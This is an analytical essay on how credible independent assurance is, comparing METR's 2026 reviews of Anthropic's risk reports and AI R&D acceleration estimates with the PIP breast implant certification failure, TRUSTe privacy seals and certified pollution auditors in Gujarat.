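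The four companies let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought. According to METR (2026), each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. METR said it had left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the public report noted otherwise. These terms were better for readers than those of the reviews earlier that year. When METR reviewed Anthropic's survey, Anthropic could veto publication.

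A lighter review followed in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said at the outset of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their work was "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report from August. Anthropic again held veto and redaction rights but used neither.

### November 2026: research acceleration and the August report

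METR had much deeper access when it investigated how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the investigation and interviewed about 15 employees. They studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. They did not use the unreleased models, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they had not asked to.

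METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

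Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

On the same day, METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on what Anthropic had told the public in August. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's policy sets this threshold at twice the fastest sustained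 rate of progress before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. The threshold applies whether Anthropic observes such a rate or only expects it.

In the public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR estimated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

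The public wording was accurate about the central estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the difference is only 0.03, and METR's later estimate had an interval more than a full point wide. A reader of the public report would have thought Anthropic was safely below a threshold that it might already have passed. METR could discover this only because it had both versions, and it published the correction less than three months after the report appeared.

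Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted findings. She concluded from the published assessment and Anthropic's policy that the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November, five days after METR's publications, that it had met the threshold. It said it based this judgment on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

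### What the public could check

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its estimate of acceleration. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR listed in a table what it could and could not discuss. The items it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

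An outsider could still examine the benchmark analysis, including the choices that moved the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. METR was also able to include the scores of unreleased models, which left less room for dispute. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that ability had jumped once, with no lasting change in the pace of progress. The unreleased models' scores made that argument harder to defend.

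Readers could not check why METR settled on about 2 when its public analyses allowed such a wide range. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that the redacted evidence made a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team was not unanimous. Another team with the same documents might have settled on a different number. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

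Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted assessment to none and urged Congress to obtain the full version.

Some of METR's published qualifications did not reach a wider audience. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) introduced the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. METR had limited its claim to well-specified tasks and considered the link to broader real-world abilities uncertain. The simplification made this finding more alarming, but a reassuring verdict could lose its qualifications just as easily.

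### Generating facts and analysing evidence

In a forum post, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which also reviews AI developers' safety work, draws some distinctions that help explain what METR's reviews can establish. One is between evaluators who generate facts and those who analyse evidence. An evaluator who tests whether a model can write working attack code generates a fact. One who reads a company's risk report and asks whether its conclusion follows is analysing evidence, most of which the company produced.

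Shlegeris thinks analysis and fact generation require different skills and need not be done by the same organisation. He finds it strange that papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, often conflate them. He classifies METR's review of the sabotage report as analysis, the dangerous-capability tests of METR and Britain's AI Security Institute as fact generation, and the *Frontier Risk Report* as both.

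The distinction matters because an analyst can be rigorous and still be wrong about the facts. METR quoted enough of the survey, which Anthropic had shared with it privately, for anyone to see that "<50%" is a poor basis for "very low". But if Anthropic had misreported the answers, METR could not have discovered this through reasoning alone. The miscounted response became known because Anthropic disclosed it in correspondence.

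Shlegeris also describes what he calls "evidence-laundering", though he stresses that he doesn't mean the term as an accusation. An evaluator sees private facts, reaches a conclusion from them, and publishes only the conclusion, such as that things look fine. Readers must then trust the evaluator's reasoning as well as its honesty, whereas if it had stated the facts, they would only need to trust that it wasn't lying and could do their own reasoning.

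By this test, METR's two publications of November 2026 are quite different. In the review of the August report, METR disclosed the 1.97 figure, so readers can judge whether "less than two" was a fair description. In the acceleration assessment, much of the reasoning behind the central estimate rests on facts that METR could not state. Without this practice, the public would have had no outside estimate that drew on this evidence, but readers have to rely on METR's reputation in place of the evidence, roughly as they would when reading a certificate.

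### Access and candour

An evaluator that depends on a developer's cooperation has a reason to soften its criticism. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, which removes the most familiar conflict of interest, but it acknowledges that the companies it works with have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers charge for model use. In the November assessment, METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that a team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict checked that person's work.

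Anthropic also influenced which questions METR could answer. Midway through the investigation, the company dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so nobody can say whether the result would have embarrassed Anthropic. METR could at least tell readers that the check had been dropped.

A right of veto could do more damage, because readers would see only the reviews the developer was willing to tolerate. There was a partial safeguard in May 2026, because Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it never appeared. Anthropic also allowed the publication of a review that called the company's evidence inadequate. This is good evidence that METR could be candid about a conclusion it ultimately agreed with, but weaker evidence about what would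 happen if METR decided that a model was dangerous and Anthropic wanted to release it.

When METR published its first review in October 2025, it acknowledged that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. A company could answer a checklist falsely, choose cooperative employees for interviews, or withhold an awkward document. METR's work up to then could catch honest mistakes, such as the answer about training pressure, but it could not rule out deliberate deception.

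Evaluators could respond by giving bad marks to developers who withhold evidence, but Shlegeris thinks this would make the evaluators less credible. If an evaluator would put the risk from a developer it knew nothing about at 2%, a developer whose private records pointed to 5% would do better to keep them private. Assuming the worst whenever evidence is missing removes that incentive, but a secretive developer may in fact be safe. The website AI Lab Watch initially gave Google a poor security rating because the company had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff found the ratings less credible as a result.

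Comparisons between companies create a similar conflict, because they put pressure on the worst performer but also give each company a reason to withhold information. Shlegeris notes that METR deliberately made its *Frontier Risk Report* very hard to use for such comparisons. This may have helped METR get four competitors to cooperate, but a customer choosing between them would learn little from the report.

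The terms of METR's access have changed since the first reviews. Anthropic announced a new policy on independent evaluators in the autumn of 2026, and Brinsa cites an October Reuters report that the company was giving METR employee-level access to its models. Greater access makes it harder for a developer to hide a problem, but it also gives METR more to lose if the relationship breaks down. Only a right of access that the developer cannot withdraw would remove the second effect.

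### METR's reviews on the assurance scale

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which can show readers how deep an audit went. An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. But the auditors take much of what the company tells them at face value, so they cannot rule out deception.

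At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on direct evidence. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests and interview staff in several departments, which should expose negligence and cherry-picked results. An AAL-3 audit can detect most concealment and any large undisclosed training run. At AAL-4, even a company determined to deceive auditors could not hide a fairly small training run.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-year, at around a million dollars or more per audit. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. METR's work fits the scale only roughly, because the levels are designed for audits of a system or a company, while most of METR's reviews dealt with a single argument.

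| METR's work | Nearest level | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, October 2025 | AAL-1, with some AAL-2 documents | Ten weeks and an unredacted report, but one interview and many unverified answers |
| Sabotage, March 2026 | AAL-1 | Unredacted report and written answers from the company |
| Automated research, May 2026 | AAL-1 | Private documents and summaries, plus METR's own tests of the model |
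| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | AAL-1 or somewhat higher | METR's own tests of internal models, with non-public evidence from four companies |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Below AAL-1 | Only the internal report |
| Acceleration, November 2026 | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | Eleven weeks, internal data and about 15 interviews, but no use of unreleased models and no check of how compute was divided |

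Labels like these could keep some readers from inferring too much from a review. Anyone who knew that the May review was at AAL-1 would not assume that METR had ruled out deception. A label stating the date and what was reviewed would also have made clear that the verdict on Opus 4.6 did not cover Mythos Preview. For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues want certifications to lapse automatically when something important changes, which few certificates do now.

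But a company could also easily put "audited to AAL-2" on its website, and customers might mistake it for a grade of the product's safety, although an auditor could in principle reach AAL-2 and conclude that the safeguards were terrible. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry about auditing turning into a "checkbox exercise". Miranda Bogen, in the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, made the same complaint about companies that cite red teaming or an audit that has not made anyone safer. Experience with ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that companies would soon leave the explanation that goes with the label out of their advertisements.

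The levels also don't show how much of the evidence outsiders can check, because they measure how confident the auditor can be. The acceleration assessment ranks highest in the table, yet its central estimate is among the hardest for the public to verify. Readers of the lower-ranked May review can test its main objections against the survey wording that METR quoted. METR's redaction statements partly fill this gap, since readers can learn from them whether a company removed anything the verdict depended on.

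At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would also have an oversight body read the unredacted audit and inspect the auditor's work. Such a body could have examined the evidence behind METR's estimate without showing it to Anthropic's competitors. It could also have judged whether each redaction was necessary. METR answered that question publicly in October 2025, when the redactions were small, but did not settle it in November 2026, when they covered most of METR's best evidence.

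## PIP breast implants: a certified maker and a state-designated certifier

Unlike METR, which reviews Anthropic's reports without any official credential, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland held about as strong a credential as a private company can get. A government had designated it to check medical devices under European law, and from 1998 makers needed approval from such a body to sell breast implants in Europe. Between 1997 and 2010, TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled implants with undeclared silicone gel for more than seven of those years.

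### The fraud and its discovery

Jean-Claude Mas founded PIP in 1991. The company's paperwork for its silicone implants named a gel from the supplier Nusil, but criminal investigators established that PIP had been using a different gel since October 2002. These facts come from *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases. *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court*, a note from the London barristers' group Crown Office Chambers, describes the substitute as a cheap industrial silicone that nobody had cleared for use in the human body.

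Doctors raised the alarm about the implants. *État des lieux des contrôles opérés par les autorités sanitaires*, the French health authorities' account of their dealings with PIP, describes a growing number of reports and warnings in 2008 and 2009. The French medicines agency inspected the company in mid-March 2010 and found that many implants contained the wrong gel. It suspended the sale and use of the implants on 29 March, and PIP went into liquidation the next day. French courts later convicted PIP's managers of fraud and sentenced Mas to four years in prison.

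PIP had made nearly a million implants. As many as 400,000 women in up to 65 countries may have received them, including about 47,000 in Britain. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* reports that about 30,000 women in France received them and more than 18,000 of these women had them removed. The implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, so the French health ministry recommended removal as a precaution. After a patient died of a rare lymphoma in 2011, the ministry asked the national cancer institute to investigate. The institute found no higher risk of that cancer with PIP implants than with other brands.

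### What TÜV Rheinland had to check

Under the European directive on medical devices, each government designated certifiers, called "notified bodies", established in its own country. A manufacturer could hire any of them, anywhere in Europe. For devices in the highest risk class, which has included breast implants since 2003, the certifier examined the design file, which describes the product and its materials, and audited the quality system, the company's controls on design, manufacture and final inspection. If both were satisfactory, it issued two certificates. The manufacturer then declared that its product met the law's requirements and put the CE mark on it.

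TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. It approved the design file in March 2004, about 17 months after PIP began using the other gel. The file may have described an acceptable implant, but PIP was no longer reliably making it.

Certifiers generally returned once a year. TÜV Rheinland told the French courts that auditors were expected to work by sampling, which meant reading documents, questioning employees and following randomly chosen batches through production. The commercial court in Toulon found that TÜV's auditors had announced their visits in advance and had never taken an implant from the production line for analysis. The auditors made 13 checks between 1997 and 2010, and none exposed the fraud.

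The government that designated a certifier was poorly placed to notice such a failure. It received information about the certificates the certifier had issued, suspended or refused, but the audit reports went to the manufacturer. It could ask for more information, but the directive did not require certifiers to send it their files. The French health authorities observed that the system therefore depended on trust, competence and transparency.

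### What surgeons and patients took the mark to mean

TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) states that the company "never tested the implants manufactured by PIP" and that it certified PIP's quality management system, as the law required. Few patients could have guessed this from the CE mark on a medical product. Surgeons relied on the mark too. DW's *TÜV liable in PIP trial* (2013) quotes Mario Ceravolo, of an association of Italian aesthetic doctors, complaining that the doctors had been "tricked by a product that carried the CE label".

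In *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), France's Cour de cassation held that the CE mark exists to assure people that a product's manufacture has undergone strict checks, particularly for health and safety. The mark therefore inspires confidence in users, including those outside the European Union, and the court allowed women and distributors in other parts of the world to claim compensation. People can more easily read broad assurance into the CE mark, which goes on the product itself, than into the management-system certificates that AI companies advertise.

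It is harder to tell how much of this confidence came from TÜV Rheinland's credential. Most patients had probably never heard of notified bodies, and surgeons could not compare certified implants with uncertified ones, which the law kept off the market. But PIP could not lawfully have used the mark without TÜV Rheinland's certificates, which TÜV Rheinland could issue only because the state had designated it. Patients who relied on the mark were therefore relying indirectly on that designation, even if they knew nothing about the certifier.

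In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration itself decides whether to approve silicone implants, using clinical studies that manufacturers supply. It never approved PIP's silicone implants. Even so, the agency might not have caught the fraud, since PIP changed the gel only in 2002 and could have deceived American regulators as well.

### The Schmitt ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud came to light. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive required of a certifier, and the EU court answered in February 2017 in *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*.

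The Court ruled that a certifier has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through a manufacturer's business records. However, if there is evidence that a device may not meet the directive's requirements, the certifier must take all the steps needed to fulfil its obligations. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, note that the Court also confirmed that the certifier's role is to protect the people who use the device. National courts decide whether a certifier that fails in this role owes those people compensation.

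Under the ruling, a certifier has to look harder only once it has a warning sign, but the clearest warning sign may be in records that it has no general duty to read. A certifier that looks at very little will therefore have few reasons to look further. Whether the duty to look harder arises depends on what a competent auditor should notice during a routine visit, and national courts have disagreed about that.

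Four months after the ruling, the German court rejected Schmitt's claim for 40,000 euros (DW, *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants*, 2017). TÜV Rheinland counts more than 240 German decisions in its favour, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also dismissed claims.

### The French litigation

French courts reversed their position on TÜV Rheinland's liability several times. In November 2013 the Toulon court held the company liable to about 1,600 women and several distributors, who had together sought more than 50 million euros. The company had to pay 5.8 million euros in provisional compensation. In July 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ruled that the certifier had met its obligations, and Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the women would have to pay the money back.

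The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in October 2018 and sent the case to Paris, where the court of appeal held in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). By then the Aix court had also ruled against the company in a separate group of cases. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others, whose documents did not establish that they had received the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021).

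PIP's purchasing records contained the decisive evidence. Its purchases of the approved Nusil gel fell sharply from 2002, and it bought none in 2004. Yet that year it made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain the gel, as many as in the previous three years combined. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer system but did not add fake purchases of Nusil gel. TÜV Rheinland's auditors inspected the purchasing department during audits between November 2004 and February 2009, and some of them told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit.

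The Aix court concluded that this mismatch was an obvious anomaly and should have led to an unannounced visit. In its view, the visit would have found the unapproved gel, because PIP's employees hid it only when they knew auditors were coming. A phone call to Nusil asking how much gel it had delivered would also have been enough.

The two appeal courts disagreed about when the certifier's liability began. The Aix court chose April 2001, before the fraud started. The Paris court chose September 2006, although it had found that PIP's gel purchases were already too small before then. On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation rejected both dates as contradictory, but it upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, the court also overturned a ruling from Versailles and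 sent all the cases to the appeal court in Lyon.

The Cour de cassation followed the same principle in later rulings, in January and June 2024. It held that a certifier can be liable for failing to make an unannounced inspection, or an inspection that the facts called for, if that inspection could have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

Awards to individual women have been modest. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that 13 women were awarded an average of 16,555 euros. In January 2024 a court ordered the company to pay more than ten million euros to 605 of 1,319 claimants, or roughly 16,500 euros each, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros in breast* (2024). But there are many possible claimants. In 2018 a lawyer for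 the victims calculated a total of 6 billion euros by multiplying 15,000 euros by 400,000 women, though many of those women will never bring a successful claim.

### TÜV Rheinland's defence

TÜV Rheinland argues in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that it was the victim of a sophisticated fraud. PIP gave TÜV Rheinland's auditors extensive paperwork about the declared gel and hid all trace of the undeclared one. The criminal courts agreed that PIP had defrauded its certifier, and that finding became final in 2018. The finding rebuts any suggestion that TÜV Rheinland was an accomplice, but it does not show that the auditors were careful.

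TÜV Rheinland's argument about the purchasing records is stronger. It told the courts that, to find the shortage, an auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel among many raw materials, including seven other Nusil gels. The auditor would then have had to count only the implants that used that gel, work out how much they needed, and allow for existing stocks and cancelled orders. Nobody would do this routinely for every ingredient. TÜV Rheinland also pointed out that, according to the French health authorities, the reported rupture rate for PIP's silicone implants was around 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, about average for the industry, and rose only at the end of 2009.

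For these reasons, a sampling audit could easily have missed a small shortage, but it is difficult to excuse missing a whole year with no gel purchases. Old stock could explain the figures only if PIP had started 2004 with enough gel for as many implants as it had made in the previous three years, even though it had been buying much less since 2002. An auditor could have noticed that this was odd without exact figures.

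The Paris proceedings also revealed that auditors had repeatedly found serious departures from the approved quality system in sterilisation, complaint handling and the reporting of safety incidents. Auditors from TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary played these down, recommended that PIP keep its certificate, and grew steadily closer to the company. Prescrire, a French medical journal, adds that the subsidiary both audited its client and handled the client's payments.

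The French courts saw this as a failure of conduct, because TÜV Rheinland had the means to find the fraud and ignored the signs. The German view is that TÜV Rheinland followed the rules, which required too little. The French view fits the evidence from 2004 better, but the German view is more damaging to the certification system because it implies that a certifier could meet every legal duty for seven years and still fail to catch the wrong gel. If the German view is right, governments needed to change the rules as well as find better auditors.

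### New rules for certifiers

In September 2013 the European Commission recommended that certifiers visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every three years. It also introduced joint assessment, in which officials from the Commission and two other countries accompany the national authority when it assesses a certifier, so outsiders can see whether a government is lenient towards its own certifiers. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, a law firm's commentary on the early French rulings, described those rulings and the 2013 European changes as having potentially far-reaching consequences for certifiers.

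The Medical Device Regulation followed in 2017, and Wery (2017), in *Voici le nouveau cadre juridique pour les dispositifs médicaux*, presented it as a consequence of the implant scandal. Certifiers that wanted to work under it had to apply for designation again and undergo a joint assessment. Auditors must now make unannounced visits and test samples of the product during them. For the riskiest devices, certifiers must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials a manufacturer has bought match the number of devices it has made. The same check at PIP in November 2004 would have shown that the company had made about 20,000 implants but had bought no gel.

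Certifiers must make unannounced visits at least once every five years, a weaker requirement than the Commission had earlier recommended. PIP used the unapproved gel for nearly seven and a half years, so this rule would have required at least one visit in that time, but possibly not until almost five years had passed. The doctors' reports would still have mattered, because a certifier can visit sooner if it has reason to.

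Europe had roughly 80 certifiers for medical devices before the reforms and fewer than 60 by 2018. The net drop is only a rough measure of discipline, because it includes certifiers that gave up their designation or merged as well as those that lost it. Some may have left because they were incompetent, and others because they were small and could not afford the new requirements.

The stricter rules also created a long backlog. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications for certificates under the new regulation, and certifiers had issued 1,990. Fearing shortages of medical devices, the European Union extended the deadlines in March 2023, to the end of 2027 for riskier devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. Manufacturers that met certain conditions could meanwhile keep selling products under certificates from the old system, whose failings had prompted the reform.

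### The credential as a lever

Governments could impose all this because no certifier could work without designation. This is good evidence for the policing hypothesis, but the policing came late. The old directive already required governments to withdraw designation from a certifier that no longer met the criteria. Yet it was doctors and the French medicines agency that exposed PIP, and the main reforms came more than three years later.

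Designation was also a poor way to punish past mistakes. The TÜV Rheinland subsidiary that certified PIP is designated under the new regulation. It may well have improved since 2010, and the new assessments covered its present competence. The financial penalty came from private lawsuits in France, which lawmakers would limit if they gave licensed evaluators immunity.

The reforms' more frequent surprise visits should catch more substitutions like PIP's, because a laboratory can identify a gel and an auditor can compare an invoice with a production record. Auditors have no such direct way to check an AI model's hidden dispositions.

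## Privacy seals and pollution auditors: two measured tests of credentials

PIP was one client of one certifier, so its case can't show how often credentialed auditors are wrong. Researchers have measured this in two other fields by gathering their own evidence about things auditors had already approved. One study compared websites that displayed a privacy seal with websites that did not. In the other, engineers made unannounced visits to Indian factories to remeasure pollution that officially certified auditors had just reported.

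### Who bought the TRUSTe seal

A privacy seal is a badge that a certifier lets a website display, usually on its registration or checkout page, as a sign that the site treats visitors' data properly. In the 2000s the best-known certifier was TRUSTe, which began as a Californian nonprofit in 1997. Its main competitor was BBBOnLine, from the Better Business Bureau (BBB). The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cited both in 1999, when it endorsed private certification as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

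Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than sites without one. He checked about half a million of the web's most popular sites, as ranked by a large American internet provider, against the certifiers' membership lists. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address into each web form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each program a site offered, using a separate virtual computer for each, and scanned that computer for spyware. Other checks looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

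| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBB's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBB's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is reassuring evidence only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites held TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less on seeing the seal.

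Edelman explains this by adverse selection. In insurance, for example, the people most eager to buy a policy are often those most likely to claim. Similarly, a website with a good reputation gains little from a badge, while one that hides spyware in its downloads gains more because visitors have reason to be wary of it. If the certifier barely checks, the badge costs the spyware site no more than it costs an honest one.

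Adverse selection can outweigh the benefit of real checks. Suppose that 2.5% of all sites are untrustworthy, but 10% of those that apply for a seal are. The certifier rejects half of the bad applicants and none of the good ones. Out of 100 applicants, it certifies 90 good sites and five bad ones, so 5.3% of certified sites are untrustworthy, about twice the rate among all sites. The seal is therefore a warning sign, even though the certifier's checks were useful. Any voluntary certificate carries this risk, including those that AI companies buy.

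TRUSTe seems to have checked little. It relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and users' complaints. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had revoked two certifications in ten years. Members paid it up to $7,999 a year, so each refusal or revocation would have cost it money.

### Objections to the comparison

TRUSTe's members still did worse than other sites when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms. He made this comparison because members might have run more complicated websites, which have more ways to fail an automated test. The result also held when he allowed for a site's popularity and its type of web address. The gap looks smaller on TRUSTe's full membership list for January 2006, where 3.4% of 1,554 sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites,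 but the 2.5% figure covers only popular sites.

TRUSTe objected to the use of SiteAdvisor as a measure, calling it a potentially useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. It also said that two of the four companies Edelman had singled out were no longer in its programme, and blamed a database error for the listing of a third. TRUSTe acknowledged that its programme would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy". This is an odd defence for a certifier, because wrongly granting a seal is the error that hurts visitors.

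The objection to SiteAdvisor is partly valid, because TRUSTe's rules for websites did not limit how much email a member could send or what software it could bundle with a download. A site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests and still obey the rules, so some of the 50 failures may reflect the rules' narrow scope rather than careless checking. But visitors were unlikely to know what the rules covered. A tester gave an email address to MaxMoolah, a TRUSTe member whose privacy policy allowed it to share the address, and received 485 emails in a week.

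BBB's seal looks better, but the evidence for it is weak. At the general rate, about seven of its 287 members would have been untrustworthy, and Edelman found three. The difference was not statistically significant in any of his analyses. BBB's strict requirements may have helped. It evaluated applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local chapter and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. These requirements also kept the programme small. BBB had issued only 631 of these certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later closed the programme to new applicants. Its less demanding "reliability" seal had about 50,000 members, who were somewhat less trustworthy.

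Edelman compared existing sites rather than assigning seals at random, so he could not show that a seal made any site worse. Some sites may have been bad when they applied for a seal, and others may have deteriorated after they received one. A visitor deciding whether to enter a credit card number does not need to know which, but a regulator does, because stricter entry checks would keep out the bad applicants, while only later reviews would catch sites that had deteriorated.

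The study also doesn't show how many visitors the seal misled. Companies would not have paid for the seal if every visitor had known what it was worth, yet hundreds renewed each year. They could easily have tested its effect by showing it to only some visitors, so it presumably brought in business. Edelman suggests that people were slow to learn. SiteAdvisor later judged none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 untrustworthy, but the share of members it judged untrustworthy rose unevenly to 3.4% by 2006. Later, worse members may have benefited from the early members' reputation. TRUSTe's terms and conditions prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

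### The reviews that TRUSTe skipped

TRUSTe told the public that it reviewed every member each year. In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement of charges that this was untrue. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015), TRUSTe did not conduct the annual review in more than 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. A visitor who clicked a member's seal reached a page confirming the member's name and the seal's validity date, neither of which showed that anyone had done that year's review.

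TRUSTe replied that the missing reviews made up less than 10% of those due in the period, that they all involved clients with multi-year agreements, and that it had corrected the process. If so, most members got their reviews. But skipping the others was a plain failure of conduct that needed no advanced method to detect, since TRUSTe's own records would presumably have shown which reviews were missing.

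The complaint also alleged that TRUSTe kept recertifying clients whose privacy policies called it a nonprofit, even after it became a for-profit company in July 2008. TRUSTe paid $200,000. In March 2015, the FTC (2015) approved a final order that forbids the company to misrepresent its certification process or corporate status.

TRUSTe held an official credential for part of its work. The FTC had approved it to run a "safe harbour" programme under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, in which websites that follow the programme's rules gain protection from enforcement. The 2014 settlement left this approval in place but required TRUSTe to keep fuller records and report more about the programme. In April 2017 TRUSTe settled a second case, with New York's attorney general. According to the law firm Hunton (2017), the attorney general alleged that TRUSTe had failed to scan the children's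 pages of most or all of its 32 customers' websites for other companies' tracking software.

TRUSTe said that New York had investigated the period before the FTC's order, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications*. The second case is therefore not evidence of a relapse, but it does suggest that TRUSTe was neglecting important checks while it had federal approval, and that a state authority pursued the problem with the scans.

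The company, now called TrustArc, announced a "TRUSTe Responsible AI Certification" in March 2024 (TrustArc, 2024). TrustArc's sales page, *Responsible AI Certification*, lists "Safe" among the qualities assessed. Buyers receive a seal, a letter they can show to others, an annual review and advice on fixing whatever the assessment finds. ISO/IEC 42006 bars ISO certifiers from advising their clients on managing AI, but it does not apply to TrustArc's scheme, which is the company's own. A buyer would be wise to ask for the date and findings of the latest review, although the failings of a decade ago do not show that the AI seal is worthless.

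### Certified auditors in Gujarat

Adverse selection matters less when the law makes an audit compulsory. In 1996, the High Court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. A plant that doesn't submit one risks being closed and losing its water and electricity. Some plants still avoid the audit, usually by claiming that the rule does not apply to them.

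The state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, already certified the auditors and had to recertify each team every two years. A team had four members, with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. It could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. If the regulator found a report to be inaccurate, it could decertify the auditor and void that auditor's reports on other plants. On paper, the regulator had much of the power that advocates of accrediting AI auditors want.

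But each plant chose its own auditor and paid them directly, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking and analysing the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Both auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At such prices, some auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

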